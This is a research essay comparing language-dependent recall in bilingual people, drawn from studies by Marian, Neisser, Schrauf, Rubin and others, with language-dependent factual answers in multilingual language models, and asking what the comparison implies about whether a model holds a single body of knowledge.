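# Language-dependent memory in bilinguals and what it implies about knowledge in multilingual language models

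## Why compare a bilingual person with a multilingual model?

Language-dependent memory is the tendency of bilingual people to recall something better, or to recall something different, when asked in the language in which they formed the memory. *Language-Dependent Memory in Bilingualism* (Fernandez-Duque, Standley and colleagues, 2025) describes a co-author who grew up in Moldova speaking Romanian and moved to the United States at 17. This person easily recalls their childhood telephone number when asked in Romanian, but struggles to report the digits when asked in English.

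Something similar happens with multilingual language models, AI systems each trained on text in many languages. Aggarwal, Tanmay and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models' Factuality Depends on the Language of Inquiry*, asked several models which country Rashed Al Shashai comes from. The models correctly answered Saudi Arabia when asked in Arabic, but failed to do so when asked in English, Hindi or Swahili.

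Newer models still behave this way. In *When Trivia Is Not Trivial*, Mosolova and Seddah (2026) tested 30 freely downloadable models on the same 3,300 quiz questions in six European languages. Average accuracy ranged from 45% in Dutch to 51% in English and French. In *INCLUDE-2.0*, Romanou, Grandury and colleagues (2026) collected exam questions from 86 countries and had a model translate them into English. On questions about a particular region, four leading commercial models scored 4.3 to 9.7 percentage points higher in the original language than in English, though faulty translations may explain part of the gap. *Knowledge Localization in Mixture-of-Experts LLMs Using Cross-Lingual Inconsistency* (2026) reports that the inconsistency has moved to new tasks as models have improved, and that it is more common with rarer facts.

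### The inference and the bilingual reply

One conclusion people draw from such results is that a model has no single body of knowledge. Set out in steps, the argument is short:

1. The model gives different answers to the same question in different languages.
2. A single knower, drawing on one body of information, would give the same answer in every language.
3. So there is no single knower behind the model's answers.

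Parts of this argument have already been published. Aggarwal and colleagues ask whether models merely hold "isolated linguistic silos". Ohmer, Bruni and Hupkes (2024) give the fullest defence of the second step in *From Form(s) to Meaning*, starting with an example from the philosopher Gottlob Frege. "The morning star" and "the evening star" both name the planet Venus. Someone who doesn't know this may well answer differently under the two names, but someone who does should report the same facts under either. Ohmer and colleagues extend the point to translation. They had GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model from 2023, translate its own test questions, so that the two versions meant the same thing according to the model's own translation, and then compared its answers. They found inconsistencies in every task and concluded that the model worked out its response separately for each wording.

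*Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024) points out that the philosophers Donald Davidson and David Lewis treated coherence as a precondition for attributing any beliefs. On that view, if a speaker's answers shifted with every rewording of a question, we would have no grounds for crediting the speaker with beliefs, even muddled ones. Josh Batson, a researcher at Anthropic, is untroubled by this kind of conclusion. In The Decoder's *AI models don't have a unified "self"*, he compares a model that contradicts itself to a book that praises pizza on one page and pasta on another, so that it makes no sense to ask which food the book really prefers.

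The argument works in only one direction. Even if a model gave the same answers in every language, that would not prove it had one body of knowledge, because, as Ohmer and colleagues concede, it might have mastered each language separately. *Beneath the Surface of Consistency* (2024) reports evidence that models can be highly consistent across two languages without a shared internal representation of the facts, particularly when the languages use different scripts.

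The comparison with bilinguals challenges the second step, which infers separate bodies of knowledge from different answers in different languages. Bilingual people also answer differently in different languages, yet nobody thinks the person from Moldova is two knowers because they can recall a telephone number in only one language. If a single body of knowledge can produce different answers in a person, the second step is false as it stands and the conclusion does not follow.

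Even if this reply succeeds, it would only expose a gap in the argument, without showing that a model has one body of knowledge. The reply also weakens if the differences turn out to be mild in humans but severe in models, or if the human differences have a cause that models lack. Ohmer and colleagues use bilinguals for the opposite purpose, as a contrast to GPT-3.5. They cite research in which bilinguals keep the words of their two languages separate but share the meanings between them. Both claims about bilinguals could be true if a person can have a memory without being able to recall it.

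### Having a memory and reaching it

Encoding is forming a memory, which includes storing some of the circumstances along with the content. Retrieval is bringing a stored memory back. A cue is anything present at retrieval that helps, such as a word, a place or the language of the conversation. The usual explanation of the telephone case is that Romanian was part of the circumstances at encoding, so a question in Romanian provides a cue that a question in English doesn't.

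Psychologists also distinguish episodic memory, which covers events in one's own life and their settings, from semantic memory, which covers general knowledge, such as the fact that Hawaii is an island. Experimenters have found language effects in both, including in the life events that bilinguals recount. A language model has no life of its own to recall, so the direct comparison is with semantic memory.

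*Availability Versus Accessibility of Information in Memory for Words* (Tulving and Pearlstone, 1966) is a classic demonstration of the difference between having a memory and being able to retrieve it. The researchers played recorded word lists to 929 high-school students around Toronto. Each word or small group of words followed the name of its category, such as "weapons" before "bomb, cannon". The students had to remember the words but could ignore the category names. Afterwards, half of each class wrote down the words they remembered on blank numbered lines, while the other half used sheets with the category names printed on them.

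The category names helped with all nine lists, although for one list the gain was too small to be statistically reliable. The effect was largest for the list of 48 words in 48 categories, where students with the names recalled 19.8 more words on average (roughly 36 against 16). Everyone in a class had heard the same list in the same way up to the moment of recall, so the difference could not lie in what they had stored. Lucky guessing explains little of it. For one list, Tulving and Pearlstone estimated that guesses would add about 0.16 of a word, but the real gain was 1.7 words. When the students with blank sheets tried again with the category names, they recalled more words than before on eight of the nine lists.

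Tulving and Pearlstone call a memory available if it is stored, and accessible if the present cues bring it back. Recalling a memory with a new cue is good evidence that it was already available, but failing to recall it never proves that it was absent, because an untried cue might have worked.

Recall also varies when the question stays the same. Koriat (2000) stresses that people store far more than they can retrieve at any moment, and describes an experiment by Tulving in which people studied a word list and then tried to recall it three times in a row. They recalled only about half of the words on all three attempts. *Knowledge Localization in Mixture-of-Experts LLMs Using Cross-Lingual Inconsistency* notes that models' answers can also change between two runs of the same question, more so in languages with little training text. Some of what looks like an effect of language, in people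 or in models, may be this ordinary variation. The variation also casts doubt on the second step of the argument even within one language, since a person asked the same question twice may succeed once and fail once.

### First, second and balanced

A bilingual person's first language is the one they acquired first, usually at home, and their second language is one they learned later. The first language may not remain the stronger one, especially if they emigrated young. A balanced bilingual is about equally proficient in both.

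Differences in proficiency could also explain any difference in performance between languages. A student who answers badly in a weak second language may know the fact but struggle with the question. Fernandez-Duque and colleagues report that when proficiency in the second language is low, being tested in that language hurts performance more than matching the language of learning helps it. Balanced bilinguals therefore give clearer evidence about memory. The same problem arises with models, and Romanou and colleagues address it by including questions in subjects such as mathematics, whose answers don't depend on region. If a model's accuracy drops on those questions too, weak proficiency in the language is at least part of the cause.

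### How a model comes to hold facts

A language model is a neural network, in effect a very large set of adjustable numbers, called parameters, that turn text into a prediction of what comes next. During training, developers run huge amounts of text through the network, and an automatic procedure slightly adjusts the parameters to improve its predictions. The network acquires facts through these adjustments, without anyone entering them one at a time. For example, if many documents mention that the band Oasis played its first gig at the Boardwalk club, the adjustments that make those sentences easier to predict also store the fact in the parameters. Further training then enables the network to answer questions. A multilingual model uses the same set of parameters for every language.

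The texts in different languages do not all contain the same facts, however. *Cross-Lingual Exploration for Parametric Knowledge* (Diskind, Trainin and colleagues, 2026) tested models on facts about people, places and things that have a Wikipedia article in just one of twelve languages. A model was presumably trained on such a fact mainly in that language, which is the closest equivalent to the language in which a person learned something.

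*Lost in Multilinguality* traced how models process factual questions and found that they carry the information in a language-independent form through most of their layers (the successive stages of computation) and convert it into a particular language only in the last few. Wrong answers often arose during this conversion. *PolyFact* (2026) sums up studies of this kind and concludes that gaps between languages need not mean that knowledge is missing. A model may instead fail to connect the question with the language-independent form, or fail to put the result into the right words.

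The distinction between available and accessible knowledge therefore applies to models to some extent, and Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tried to measure it in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*. They took 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. To test whether a model had stored a fact, they supplied the passage leading up to it and checked whether the model could complete the statement or answer a question about it. To test recall, they asked about the fact without that passage, using two phrasings in each direction (where Oasis first played, and who first played at the Boardwalk). OpenAI's GPT-5 and Google's Gemini 3 had stored 95–98% of the facts, yet failed to recall between a quarter and a third of them directly. Part of that gap comes from the scoring, because one success counted as storage, while recall required success on all four questions. The result shows that models can store facts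 they fail to produce, but because the study did not vary the language, it does not show whether a change of language is one of the causes.

### Four ways an answer can differ by language

"Different answers in different languages" covers several things, and they bear very unequally on the argument.

In the mildest case, the person answers correctly in both languages but takes longer in one. Delay alone doesn't undermine the idea of a single knower. Fernandez-Duque and colleagues review studies in which bilingual students solved mathematical problems more slowly and less accurately when they were tested in a language other than the one they were taught in. Response time means little in a model, where the closest counterpart is probably extra computation. Calderon and colleagues found that leading models could produce 10–20% of the facts only after generating intermediate reasoning.

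An answer can also be missing in one language. Another member of Fernandez-Duque's group, who went to school in Argentina, can recite the multiplication table in Spanish but not in English. Diskind and colleagues found a similar case in a model when they asked it in Japanese which company built the Preconsa district. When instructed to work through English, the model wrote the name as "Prikon" and responded that it could find no information. When allowed to choose the language, it used Spanish and correctly named the company, Promotora de Construcciones, S.A. (PRECONSA). The model had the information, but working through English had garbled the name it needed to retrieve it.

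Sometimes the answers in the two languages differ but are both true. In one experiment, bilingual speakers of Mandarin and English had to name a statue of someone standing with a raised arm and looking into the distance. The Statue of Liberty and a statue of Mao both fit, and language affected which one came to mind. Other questions have answers that depend on a country the question doesn't name. Romanou and colleagues give speed limits and voting ages as examples. A model may take the language as a hint about which country the user means, but the hint is a poor one for Spanish or Arabic, which many countries share. In medicine, where health systems and expectations of treatment vary, *Perspectives on Cross-Lingual Consistency in LLMs for Medical Questions* (2026) finds researchers divided over whether answers should be the same in every language. A single well-informed person or model could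 give different true answers to either kind of question.

Contradictory answers are the hard case, because at least one of them must be false. Diskind and colleagues asked a model in Italian where the Argentine legal scholar Rubén Saúl Stiglitz took his law degree. Working through English, the model answered the University of Buenos Aires. Working through Spanish, it gave the correct answer, the National University of La Plata. Diskind and colleagues regard the English answer as a default, the likeliest university for an Argentine lawyer. If they are right, the model retrieved nothing about Stiglitz through English and guessed, so the contradiction doesn't show that it holds conflicting information. A person who can't recall an answer can say "I don't know". The tests by Romanou and colleagues and by Mosolova and Seddah don't allow for that, since a model that retrieves nothing still ends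 up with one of four options, and the score records only whether that option was right.

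## Do bilinguals remember different life events in each language?

Much of the early support for this idea came from psychotherapists. In *Language-Dependent Memory*, Marian (1999) cites Aragno and Schlachet (1996), who describe three bilingual patients whose psychoanalysis went better in their first language. Javier, Barroso and Muñoz (1993) studied five bilingual speakers and found that their memories were richer and more elaborate in the language in which the events happened.

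According to Fernandez-Duque and colleagues, therapists now use the difference deliberately. Some patients recover a traumatic memory more easily in the language in which the event happened, while others feel safer discussing it in a second language, which gives them some emotional distance. The clinical evidence is hard to interpret because a first language tends to carry more emotion and people often speak it better, so a patient may say more in it without remembering more.

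Bugelski (1977) measured the effect by asking Spanish-English bilinguals what single words made them think of. With English words, 70% of the thoughts came mainly from adult life and 13% from childhood. With the same words in Spanish, 43% came from adult life and 45% from childhood. Otoya (1987) also found that English words brought up memories from later in life than Spanish words did, but the difference was statistically reliable for only three words.

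A weakness of experiments like these is that participants can guess what the researcher hopes to find. Someone who knows they are in a memory experiment, and who hears "house" and later "casa", can go looking for a childhood memory to match the Spanish word. Psychologists call the features of an experiment that give away the expected answer "demand characteristics".

### The Russian and English interviews

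*Language-dependent recall of autobiographical memories* (Marian and Neisser, 2000) is the journal version of two experiments that Marian first presented in 1999. As a cover story, Marian and Neisser told participants that the research compared storytelling in Slavic and Germanic languages, and that they would offer some words only to help people think of stories. When they asked afterwards, they found that nobody had recognised the first experiment as a study of memory.

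The participants in that experiment were 20 Cornell University students who spoke fluent Russian and English. On average, they had immigrated to the United States at 14 and were almost 22 at the time of the study, and most preferred English. Each student gave one interview in Russian and one in English, and the order varied between students. Each interview used only one language, even for the consent form and a warm-up conversation, and students could not borrow words from the other language.

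The researchers prepared 16 prompt words, including "summer", "birthday", "doctor", "getting lost" and "blood", in English and in direct Russian translation. Each student heard eight of the words in Russian and the other eight in English. For each word, the student described the first event from their own life that came to mind.

After telling all their stories, the students said which language they had been using or hearing at the time of each event. Marian defined a "Russian memory" as one from a time when the participant spoke Russian, or when other people spoke it to or around them. She defined English memories the same way, and mixed memories as those from times when people were using both languages. The label describes the original event, whatever language the student later told it in. For example, a dinner with Russian-speaking relatives in New York would count as a Russian memory.

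Students recalled an average of 5.15 Russian memories in the Russian interview and 2.85 in the English one. They recalled 3.35 English memories in the English interview and 1.3 in the Russian one. The number of mixed memories hardly changed, at 1.45 in the Russian interview and 1.75 in the English one. Students were also younger in the events they recalled in the Russian interviews, at 13.1 years old on average, compared with 16.1 in the English ones.

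These figures show a change in which memories came to mind first. Each interview had only eight prompts, so more Russian memories meant fewer others. The students almost always recalled something, giving 318 memories in response to 320 prompts. More than a third of the events they described in English were Russian memories, so these were clearly still accessible. The experiment gives no sign that the students were unable to recall any event in the other language, as the person from Moldova nearly was with the childhood telephone number.

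In the first experiment, the language of the conversation and the language of the prompt word always went together. The second experiment, with 24 students, separated them. The student and the experimenter still spoke only Russian or only English in each interview, but the experimenter pronounced four of the eight prompts in the other language. Each of the four combinations produced 96 memories:

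| Interview language | Prompt language | Russian memories | English memories | Mixed memories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Russian | Russian | 75 | 10 | 11 |
| Russian | English | 66 | 17 | 13 |
| English | Russian | 59 | 27 | 10 |
| English | English | 48 | 37 | 11 |

(Marian's 1999 paper prints 56 instead of 66 in the second row, but its own totals require 66.)

The language of the interview and the language of the prompts both affected recall, and their effects added up. Switching the prompts from Russian to English reduced the number of Russian memories by 9 in the Russian interviews and by 11 in the English ones. Switching the interview from Russian to English reduced it by 16 when the prompts were Russian and by 18 when they were English. The interview language had the larger effect on both Russian and English memories, although the difference was statistically reliable only for English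 memories. So a single foreign word in a conversation can change what people recall, but the language of the conversation probably matters more.

### Immigrants who had used both languages for decades

In *Bilingual Autobiographical Memory in Older Adult Immigrants*, Schrauf and Rubin (1998) tested 12 people who had left Spanish-speaking countries as adults and had lived in an English-speaking culture for at least 30 years since. To prompt memories, they gave each person 50 words in Spanish on one day and 50 in English on another. The remembered events came from the same ages on both days, although the researchers had expected the Spanish words to bring back earlier events.

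After Schrauf and Rubin presented a similar result in 1997, Marian offered an explanation. Their participants had immigrated at about 28 and were now almost 65. They had used both languages for nearly four decades, so an event from age 50 could have happened in either one. The events they recalled dated, on average, from around age 40, well into this bilingual period. Since a person's age at an event didn't reliably indicate its language, Marian recommended asking which language people were speaking at the time. This explanation is reasonable, but it shows only that the null result is compatible with language-dependent memory, not that these immigrants had the effect.

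Schrauf and Rubin also asked the 12 participants to point out any memory that seemed to come to them in the language they were not using that day. About a fifth of the memories came in the other language. Those that came in Spanish were generally of events before the participants immigrated, and those that came in English were of more recent events.

Schrauf and Rubin (2000) then brought back eight of the same people for *Internal languages of retrieval*. Right after recalling each event, participants said whether the memory had come to them in Spanish, English, both or no language. The researchers explained the question by comparing memories to dreams, which some bilinguals experience in a particular language. About 20% of the memories came in no language, and 25% were "crossovers", memories that came in the language not in use that day.

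The average age at the time of the event depended heavily on the language in which the memory came:

| Language of the prompt | Language in which the memory came | Average age at the event |
|---|---|---|
| Spanish | Spanish | 28.6 |
| English | Spanish | 26.9 |
| English | English | 48.2 |
| Spanish | English | 52.9 |

The language of the session had comparatively little effect on which part of their lives these people recalled. Across all memories, their average age at the time of the event was 34.8 on the Spanish day and 36.7 on the English day. Their early memories tended to come in Spanish even during an English session.

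This evidence depends on introspection. A woman who remembers her school in Havana knows that everyone there spoke Spanish, and may conclude from this that the memory came in Spanish. Schrauf and Rubin found that memories in words were no more vivid or emotional than wordless ones, so participants weren't just using "in Spanish" to mean "vivid". But they could still have inferred the language from the setting.

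Larsen, Schrauf and colleagues (2002), in *Inner speech and bilingual autobiographical memory*, studied people with a sharper break between their languages. The participants were 20 Poles who had moved to Denmark between 1969 and 1971. Most were Jews who had lost state jobs when the government scapegoated them for the student revolt of 1968. They had not planned to leave and began learning Danish only when they arrived. Half had emigrated at about 24 and half at about 34.

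Each person responded to 50 Polish words and 50 Danish words, and said which language each memory came in. In both groups, the share of memories that came in Polish was high for the years before emigration and lower for the years after. The drop came ten years later in life for the group that had emigrated ten years later. This links the drop to emigration rather than age, because an effect of age alone would have appeared at the same age in both groups.

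Larsen and colleagues examined which language people experienced their memories in. They did not report whether Polish words brought back more events from Poland than Danish words did, which a replication of Marian and Neisser's result would need to show. Fernandez-Duque and colleagues nevertheless list the study as a replication.

### Fluency and forgetting a language

Fluency may explain some of the disagreement. In *Emerging Bilingualism* (2014), Esposito gave Spanish and English prompts to 17 Spanish-speaking immigrants to the United States. The overall result resembled Schrauf and Rubin's, with no reliable difference between participants' average age in the events they recalled after Spanish words (25.4) and after English words (26.2). But memories that came to them in Spanish dated from a much earlier age than those that came in English (23.1 against 32.2).

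Participants who were less fluent in English recalled earlier events after Spanish words, but the more fluent participants did not. In the published version, *Immigration, language proficiency, and autobiographical memories*, Esposito and Baker-Ward (2016) conclude that highly proficient bilinguals can reach the same store of concepts through either language.

Matsumoto and Stanny (2006) studied Japanese-English bilinguals and appear to have found the opposite. Esposito reports that the effect in their study was greater in people who were more likely to think in English. Esposito reconciles the two results by proposing that beginners translate every English prompt into their first language, so the language of the prompt makes no difference. The effect would then appear once English words can bring back memories directly, and fade when both languages do so equally well.

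The proposal is neat, but Esposito devised it after seeing the results it explains. The evidence for the declining part of the curve is also weak. Esposito found the link with fluency when measuring how strongly people preferred English when they could also have used Spanish, but not with any of three other measures, including people's own ratings of how well they spoke English. The curve also doesn't fit easily with Fernandez-Duque and colleagues' conclusion that language-dependent memory is strongest in balanced bilinguals.

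Some people lose their first language altogether, which allows a stricter test of whether people need the original language to recall an event. If they do, their memories should deteriorate along with the language. Sorokina's (2019) Temple University dissertation, *When Do Memories Go Away?*, compared 35 young adults who had spoken Russian as children, some of them recruited through an organisation for families who adopt from Russia and Ukraine. Twelve had kept their Russian, 13 had lost some of it and 10 had reached an advanced stage of loss.

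The people who had lost the most Russian still recalled vivid and detailed events from their Russian-speaking years, but the middle group was less confident of its memories than people who had kept the language. Sorokina's explanation is that the first group had often revisited their early memories in English and in effect stored them again in that language. Participants said that memories from their Russian years now came to them with English words.

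If Sorokina is right, the original language can help with recall without being necessary for it. The finding also counts against Schrauf and Rubin's conclusion that the language of a memory is stable. Their participants had spoken Spanish all their lives and had no need to retell their childhoods to themselves in English.

### Is it the language, or the life that went with it?

Emigrating changes more than the language a person speaks. For Marian and Neisser's students, Russian was tied to a country, a school, a set of friends and the first 14 years of life. Speaking it might have made them think of that place and time, which in turn might have brought back the memories. On this view, the real cue is the culture or the period of life, and a photograph of the old neighbourhood would have prompted the memories just as well. Larsen and colleagues acknowledge that their study cannot separate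 the effect of language from that of culture or of physical and social surroundings.

A period of life can act as a cue. Esposito cites Mace and Clevinger (2013), who found that people whose attention was drawn to a particular age recalled more events from that age in a later, unrestricted task.

Separating prompt and interview language doesn't settle the question, because the Russian word for "holiday" may itself bring Russian holidays to mind. The counts of mixed memories partly test whether speaking English simply turned the students' thoughts to their American years. If it did, both English and mixed memories should have become more common in the English interviews, since all the English memories and all but one of the mixed memories in the first experiment came from after immigration. English memories rose from 1.3 per student in the Russian interviews to 3.35 in the English ones, but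 mixed memories rose only from 1.45 to 1.75, a difference that could easily be due to chance. In the second experiment, there were slightly fewer mixed memories in English interviews (21) than in Russian ones (24).

This pattern suggests that the period of life was not the whole cause. It is weaker evidence against culture as a cause, because an occasion on which people spoke both languages probably mixed cultures too. The numbers are also small, though such memories are common enough to study properly. They made up almost a quarter of the 1,297 memories in Sorokina's later study, *Bilingual autobiographical memory*.

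Another possibility is that the interview language affected what the students chose to tell. An American high school is easier to describe in English, and the students were not allowed to mix languages. Culture may also influence the choice. Schrauf, Pavlenko and Dewaele (2003), in *Bilingual Episodic Memory*, point out that people learn from their community which stories are worth telling, and that a bilingual presumably has more than one set of these conventions.

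Some evidence suggests that the ban on mixing languages affected which memories people reported. Marian found relatively few memories from the years just after immigration, and suggested that the strain of adapting to a new country might have interfered with encoding. When Esposito let people switch languages, memories instead peaked around the time of immigration, and participants switched more often when describing events from that time. Esposito concluded that the memories had been available all along, and that Marian and Neisser's rule had excluded them.

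However, ease of telling cannot explain the whole effect. During the Russian interviews in the second experiment, the students told every story in Russian, whatever the language of the prompt. English prompts still raised the number of English memories from 10 to 17. Since the language of the telling was the same, the difference must have arisen while the students were searching for or choosing an event.

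Another way to separate language from life period is to fix the period. Kanaya, Pezdek and Marsh (2015), in *The language dependent recall effect influences the number of items recalled*, randomly assigned 39 Spanish-English bilinguals to write in one of the two languages. Everyone described one event from before the age of 10 and one from the past five years. Spanish was more likely to match the language of the childhood events, and participants writing about those events in Spanish used a greater proportion of nouns than those writing in English. The researchers took this to mean that these participants had recalled more items. They found no significant difference in the recent memories.

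The instructions specified childhood, so the result cannot be due to Spanish making people think of childhood instead of recent life. It is also unlikely that Spanish just requires more nouns, since that should have affected the recent memories too. But the proportion of nouns is an indirect measure of how much someone remembers, and Spanish may still have evoked the culture of a Spanish-speaking home.

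Bilinguals who never emigrated are another useful comparison, because their two languages don't divide their lives into periods before and after migration. *Two Measures of Bilingualism in the Memories of Immigrants and Indigenous Minorities* covers three groups of immigrants, who spoke Hebrew along with English, Georgian or Russian, and two indigenous groups, who spoke Arabic and Hebrew or Hebrew and English. More memories came in the language of the session, although as many as 48% came in the other language. Migration can't explain the results for the indigenous groups, but Arabic and Hebrew still belong to different communities. Like Schrauf and Rubin's work, the study also measures the language in which a memory came, and a person may recall the same event in either language.

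A laboratory experiment in *Do Changes in Language Context Affect Visual Memory in Bilinguals?* (Schroeder, 2019) removed culture and life period as possible explanations. English-Spanish bilinguals and a control group studied three lists of unfamiliar shapes, accompanied by language irrelevant to the task. After each list, they drew the shapes they could remember. When the language changed between the second and third lists, the bilinguals gained an advantage over the control group. The result suggests that a change of language can affect memory even for material with no cultural associations. This effect differs from the one in the interviews because the benefit came from changing the language between lists. Schroeder regards the evidence as preliminary.

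The most direct test with life events would compare memories from the same country and the same years. Many children of immigrants speak one language at home and another at school, so researchers could compare their memories from the same school year and see whether the interview language still changed which ones came up. Differences in country and period couldn't explain such a result, but other differences between home and school could. Only randomly assigning the language people used during the events would rule those out, and researchers can do that for a lesson or a story but not for the events of someone's childhood.

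Language itself probably has some effect on which life events people recall, but nobody has shown how much of the effect in Marian and Neisser's interviews was due to language alone.

### Different events or conflicting accounts?

The participants in these experiments reported different events in each language. A student who describes a birthday in Moscow when speaking Russian and a birthday in New York when speaking English has not contradicted herself, because both parties may have happened. Marian and Neisser never asked a student about the same event in both languages, so their results do not measure how often bilinguals contradict themselves.

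One anecdote from Marian comes closer to a contradiction. A woman who had lived in the United States for over a decade was asked for her apartment number in her native language. She gave the number of her old apartment in her native country, then quickly corrected herself. She said the old number had popped into her head because of the way the question was asked. Her first answer was wrong for her current home but right for her old one, and she could recall the current number without changing languages.

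Researchers have occasionally asked bilinguals to describe the same thing in both languages. In a study by Koven, reviewed in Pavlenko's *Eyewitness memory in late bilinguals* (2003), Portuguese-French bilinguals told the same personal stories in each language. The versions differed in emotional engagement, how much speech the tellers reported and how they presented themselves. Pavlenko's own study used a film so that everyone saw the same events. Russians who had learned English as a second language sometimes described the events in terms of privacy and personal space, English concepts that Russian lacks. Those who had learned English only as a foreign language recalled the film much as Russians who spoke no English did. These are differences in emphasis and interpretation, and people can interpret an event differently while agreeing on what happened.

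A study by Shaw, Garcia and Robles (1997), which Pavlenko also describes, bears more directly on whether bilinguals keep a separate record of an event in each language. English speakers and Spanish-English bilinguals watched a video of a robbery, read an account of it that contained misleading details, and then answered questions about the video. The account and the questions were sometimes in the same language and sometimes in different ones. If the bilinguals had kept separate records, false details in Spanish should have affected their answers in English less. But the misleading account had just as strong an effect when the languages differed as when they matched.

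## Do bilinguals give different answers to factual questions in each language?

Researchers can mark answers to factual questions right or wrong, which they could not do in the interviews about life events, where a prompt such as "summer" has no wrong answer. Factual questions also allow a sharper test of the argument about a single knower, because two different answers to "What is the capital of Illinois?" cannot both be true.

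### General knowledge in Mandarin and English

The question about a statue with a raised arm comes from an experiment by Marian and Kaushanskaya (2007), which Fernandez-Duque and colleagues cite as evidence that general knowledge depends on language too. The participants were 20 native Mandarin speakers. On average, they were 32 years old, had started learning English at 11 or 12, and had lived in an English-speaking country for five and a half years. They rated their spoken Mandarin at 4.8 out of 5 and their spoken English at 3.35. Each person answered 48 questions, half in Mandarin and half in English. The researchers told them that the study compared the scores of bilinguals and monolinguals, and nobody guessed its real purpose.

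The questions differed in how many correct answers they had. Many-answer questions asked for four examples of something, such as lakes or famous actors. Two-answer questions had one answer that participants had probably learned in Mandarin and one they had probably learned in English. For example, participants asked to name two lovers who died because their families disapproved could answer Romeo and Juliet or Liang Shanbo and Zhu Yingtai, the couple in a Chinese legend. When asked where and when Japan launched its first attack of the Second World War, they could answer Pearl Harbor in 1941 or Lugouqiao, near Beijing, in 1937. Single-answer questions asked participants to name, for example, the mayor of Chicago or the capital of Sichuan province.

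On many-answer and two-answer questions, the language of the question strongly affected which answers people gave:

| Kind of question | Language in which people learned the answer | Proportion when asked in Mandarin | Proportion when asked in English |
|---|---|---|---|
| Many-answer | Mandarin | .76 | .45 |
| Many-answer | English | .16 | .41 |
| Two-answer | Mandarin | .72 | .49 |
| Two-answer | English | .28 | .51 |

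The two rows for two-answer questions describe a single result, because the proportions in each column add up to 1. The score recorded which of two true answers a person gave, and switching from Mandarin to English changed 23% of the answers from one true answer to the other. The score doesn't show whether a person who named the Statue of Liberty could also have thought of Mao. Some participants may have thought of both and picked the one that was easier to name in the language of the conversation, or the one they expected the experimenter to know.

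The questions with many possible answers suggest that the influence of language lasts beyond the first answer, because people didn't drift towards answers from their other language as they gave more examples. When people were asked in Mandarin, the proportion of answers learned in Mandarin was .77 for the first example and .73 for the fourth. When they were asked in English, it was .44 for the first and .41 for the fourth. Even so, people asked in English gave slightly more answers learned in Mandarin than in English, so they had hardly lost access to what they had learned in Mandarin.

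Matching the languages had no reliable effect on accuracy for single-answer questions. Marian and Kaushanskaya measured effect size with partial eta squared, a statistic that runs from 0 (no effect) to 1. The effect size was .80 for many-answer questions, .66 for two-answer questions and .04 for single-answer questions.

The language of the question may have affected how quickly people retrieved facts. They took 3.7 seconds to retrieve a fact learned in Mandarin when asked in Mandarin and 5.6 seconds when asked in English, but the difference was statistically reliable in only one of two analyses. They showed no such delay for facts learned in English.

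With 20 people and eight single-answer questions in each language, the experiment could easily have missed a modest effect on accuracy. But the contrast with the other questions is large. This matters for the comparison with models because the strongest evidence that language changes bilinguals' factual answers comes from questions where the answers given in both languages are true.

Another weakness of the experiment is that Marian and Kaushanskaya did not control the language in which participants had learned each fact. They mostly inferred it from the question, although they also asked participants about it at the end. They chose local topics around Chicago, including its train lines, because participants might have learned general facts about the United States in Chinese before they emigrated. That was sensible, but someone could still have learned the capital of Illinois from a Mandarin-speaking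 friend. The researchers also could not separate language from culture, because the two went together with too few exceptions.

### Facts and stories learned in the laboratory

Researchers can be sure which language someone learned a fact in only if they teach it themselves. Marian and Fausey (2006) had Spanish-English bilinguals listen to material about biology, chemistry, history and mythology in one of their languages, then tested them in the same language or the other one.

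Balanced bilinguals gave more correct answers when they were tested in the language in which they had learned the material. Participants who were clearly better at one language did not.

The result for the balanced bilinguals suggests that a mismatch can make people fail to recall a fact, not just choose a different true answer. This doesn't necessarily conflict with the weak result for single-answer questions in Mandarin and English. People who live near Chicago often hear the mayor's name, perhaps in both languages, whereas Marian and Fausey's participants had just heard each fact for the first time, in only one language.

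In another experiment, reported in *The cost of changing language context*, Bilgin, Adıgüzel and colleagues (2023) divided 137 native Turkish speakers who had learned English as a second language into four groups. One group read fictional stories in Turkish and recalled them in Turkish, another did both in English, and the other two switched languages between reading and recall. People who read and recalled in the same language were more accurate, whether that language was Turkish or English. The effect did not depend on how vividly participants formed mental images.

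This is probably the best evidence that people recall new material better in the language they learned it in. The experiment was fairly large, the researchers controlled the language of learning, and a benefit that appears in both languages can't be due simply to Turkish being easier. A story is also probably less tied to a culture than a childhood in Moscow is, although a story in English may still evoke English-speaking places.

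In *The Influence of Language Congruency on Narrative Recall in Bilingual Individuals*, Foureaux-Lee, Delarazan and Reagh (2025) had 21 native speakers of both Spanish and English listen to eight stories, half in each language. Participants retold some stories immediately and others 24 hours later, either in the language they had heard or in the other one. Both the delay and the change of language affected recall in Spanish. In English, the researchers report an effect of language on immediate recall. This difference between Spanish and English is hard to interpret because the conference study was small and its published summary gives no effect sizes.

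Foureaux-Lee and colleagues also compared the content of the retellings and found that they resembled one another more than they resembled the original story, even when they were in different languages. People evidently kept and dropped many of the same things in Spanish as in English. The analysis was exploratory, but it suggests that language can have a measurable effect even when the retellings largely agree.

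### Missing answers and false ones

People who fail to recall a fact can leave the question unanswered (an omission error) or give a wrong answer (a commission error). Only a commission error can make answers in a bilingual's two languages contradict each other.

Bilgin and colleagues found false memories after a change of language, but mainly in one direction. People who read the stories in English and recalled them in Turkish were especially likely to report things that were not in the stories. If the language mismatch alone caused these errors, people who read in Turkish and recalled in English should have been just as likely to make them.

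Part of the explanation may be that people produce more false memories in their first language. Psychologists often study false memory with lists of related words. After studying a list with "bed", "rest" and "awake", for example, many people later remember "sleep", which was not on it. Sıtkı, Ikier and Şener (2024), in *Reduced False Memory in the Second Language of Turkish-English Bilinguals*, found fewer such errors in the second language, although they note that earlier results were mixed. *Bilingual Proficiency Effects on Word Recall and Recognition* reports a similar pattern in free recall, in which people write or say whatever they can remember. Participants were about as accurate in both languages but added more words that they had not studied in their first language. The proposed reason is that words in the first language bring related ideas to mind more readily, and people mistake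 those ideas for things they studied.

On this account, Bilgin and colleagues' participants may have taken in less detail from the stories because they read them in English, their weaker language, and then filled the gaps when they retold them in Turkish, their stronger one. The account is speculative, and the evidence from word lists doesn't settle it. *False memory in between-language conditions*, a review, describes an experiment in which 74 Japanese undergraduates studied word lists in Japanese and English. Their rates of false recognition were similar whichever way the language changed, though the researchers did not test the difference statistically. Retelling a story is also much harder than recognising a word, and leaves more room for invention.

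### A mismatch or a weak language?

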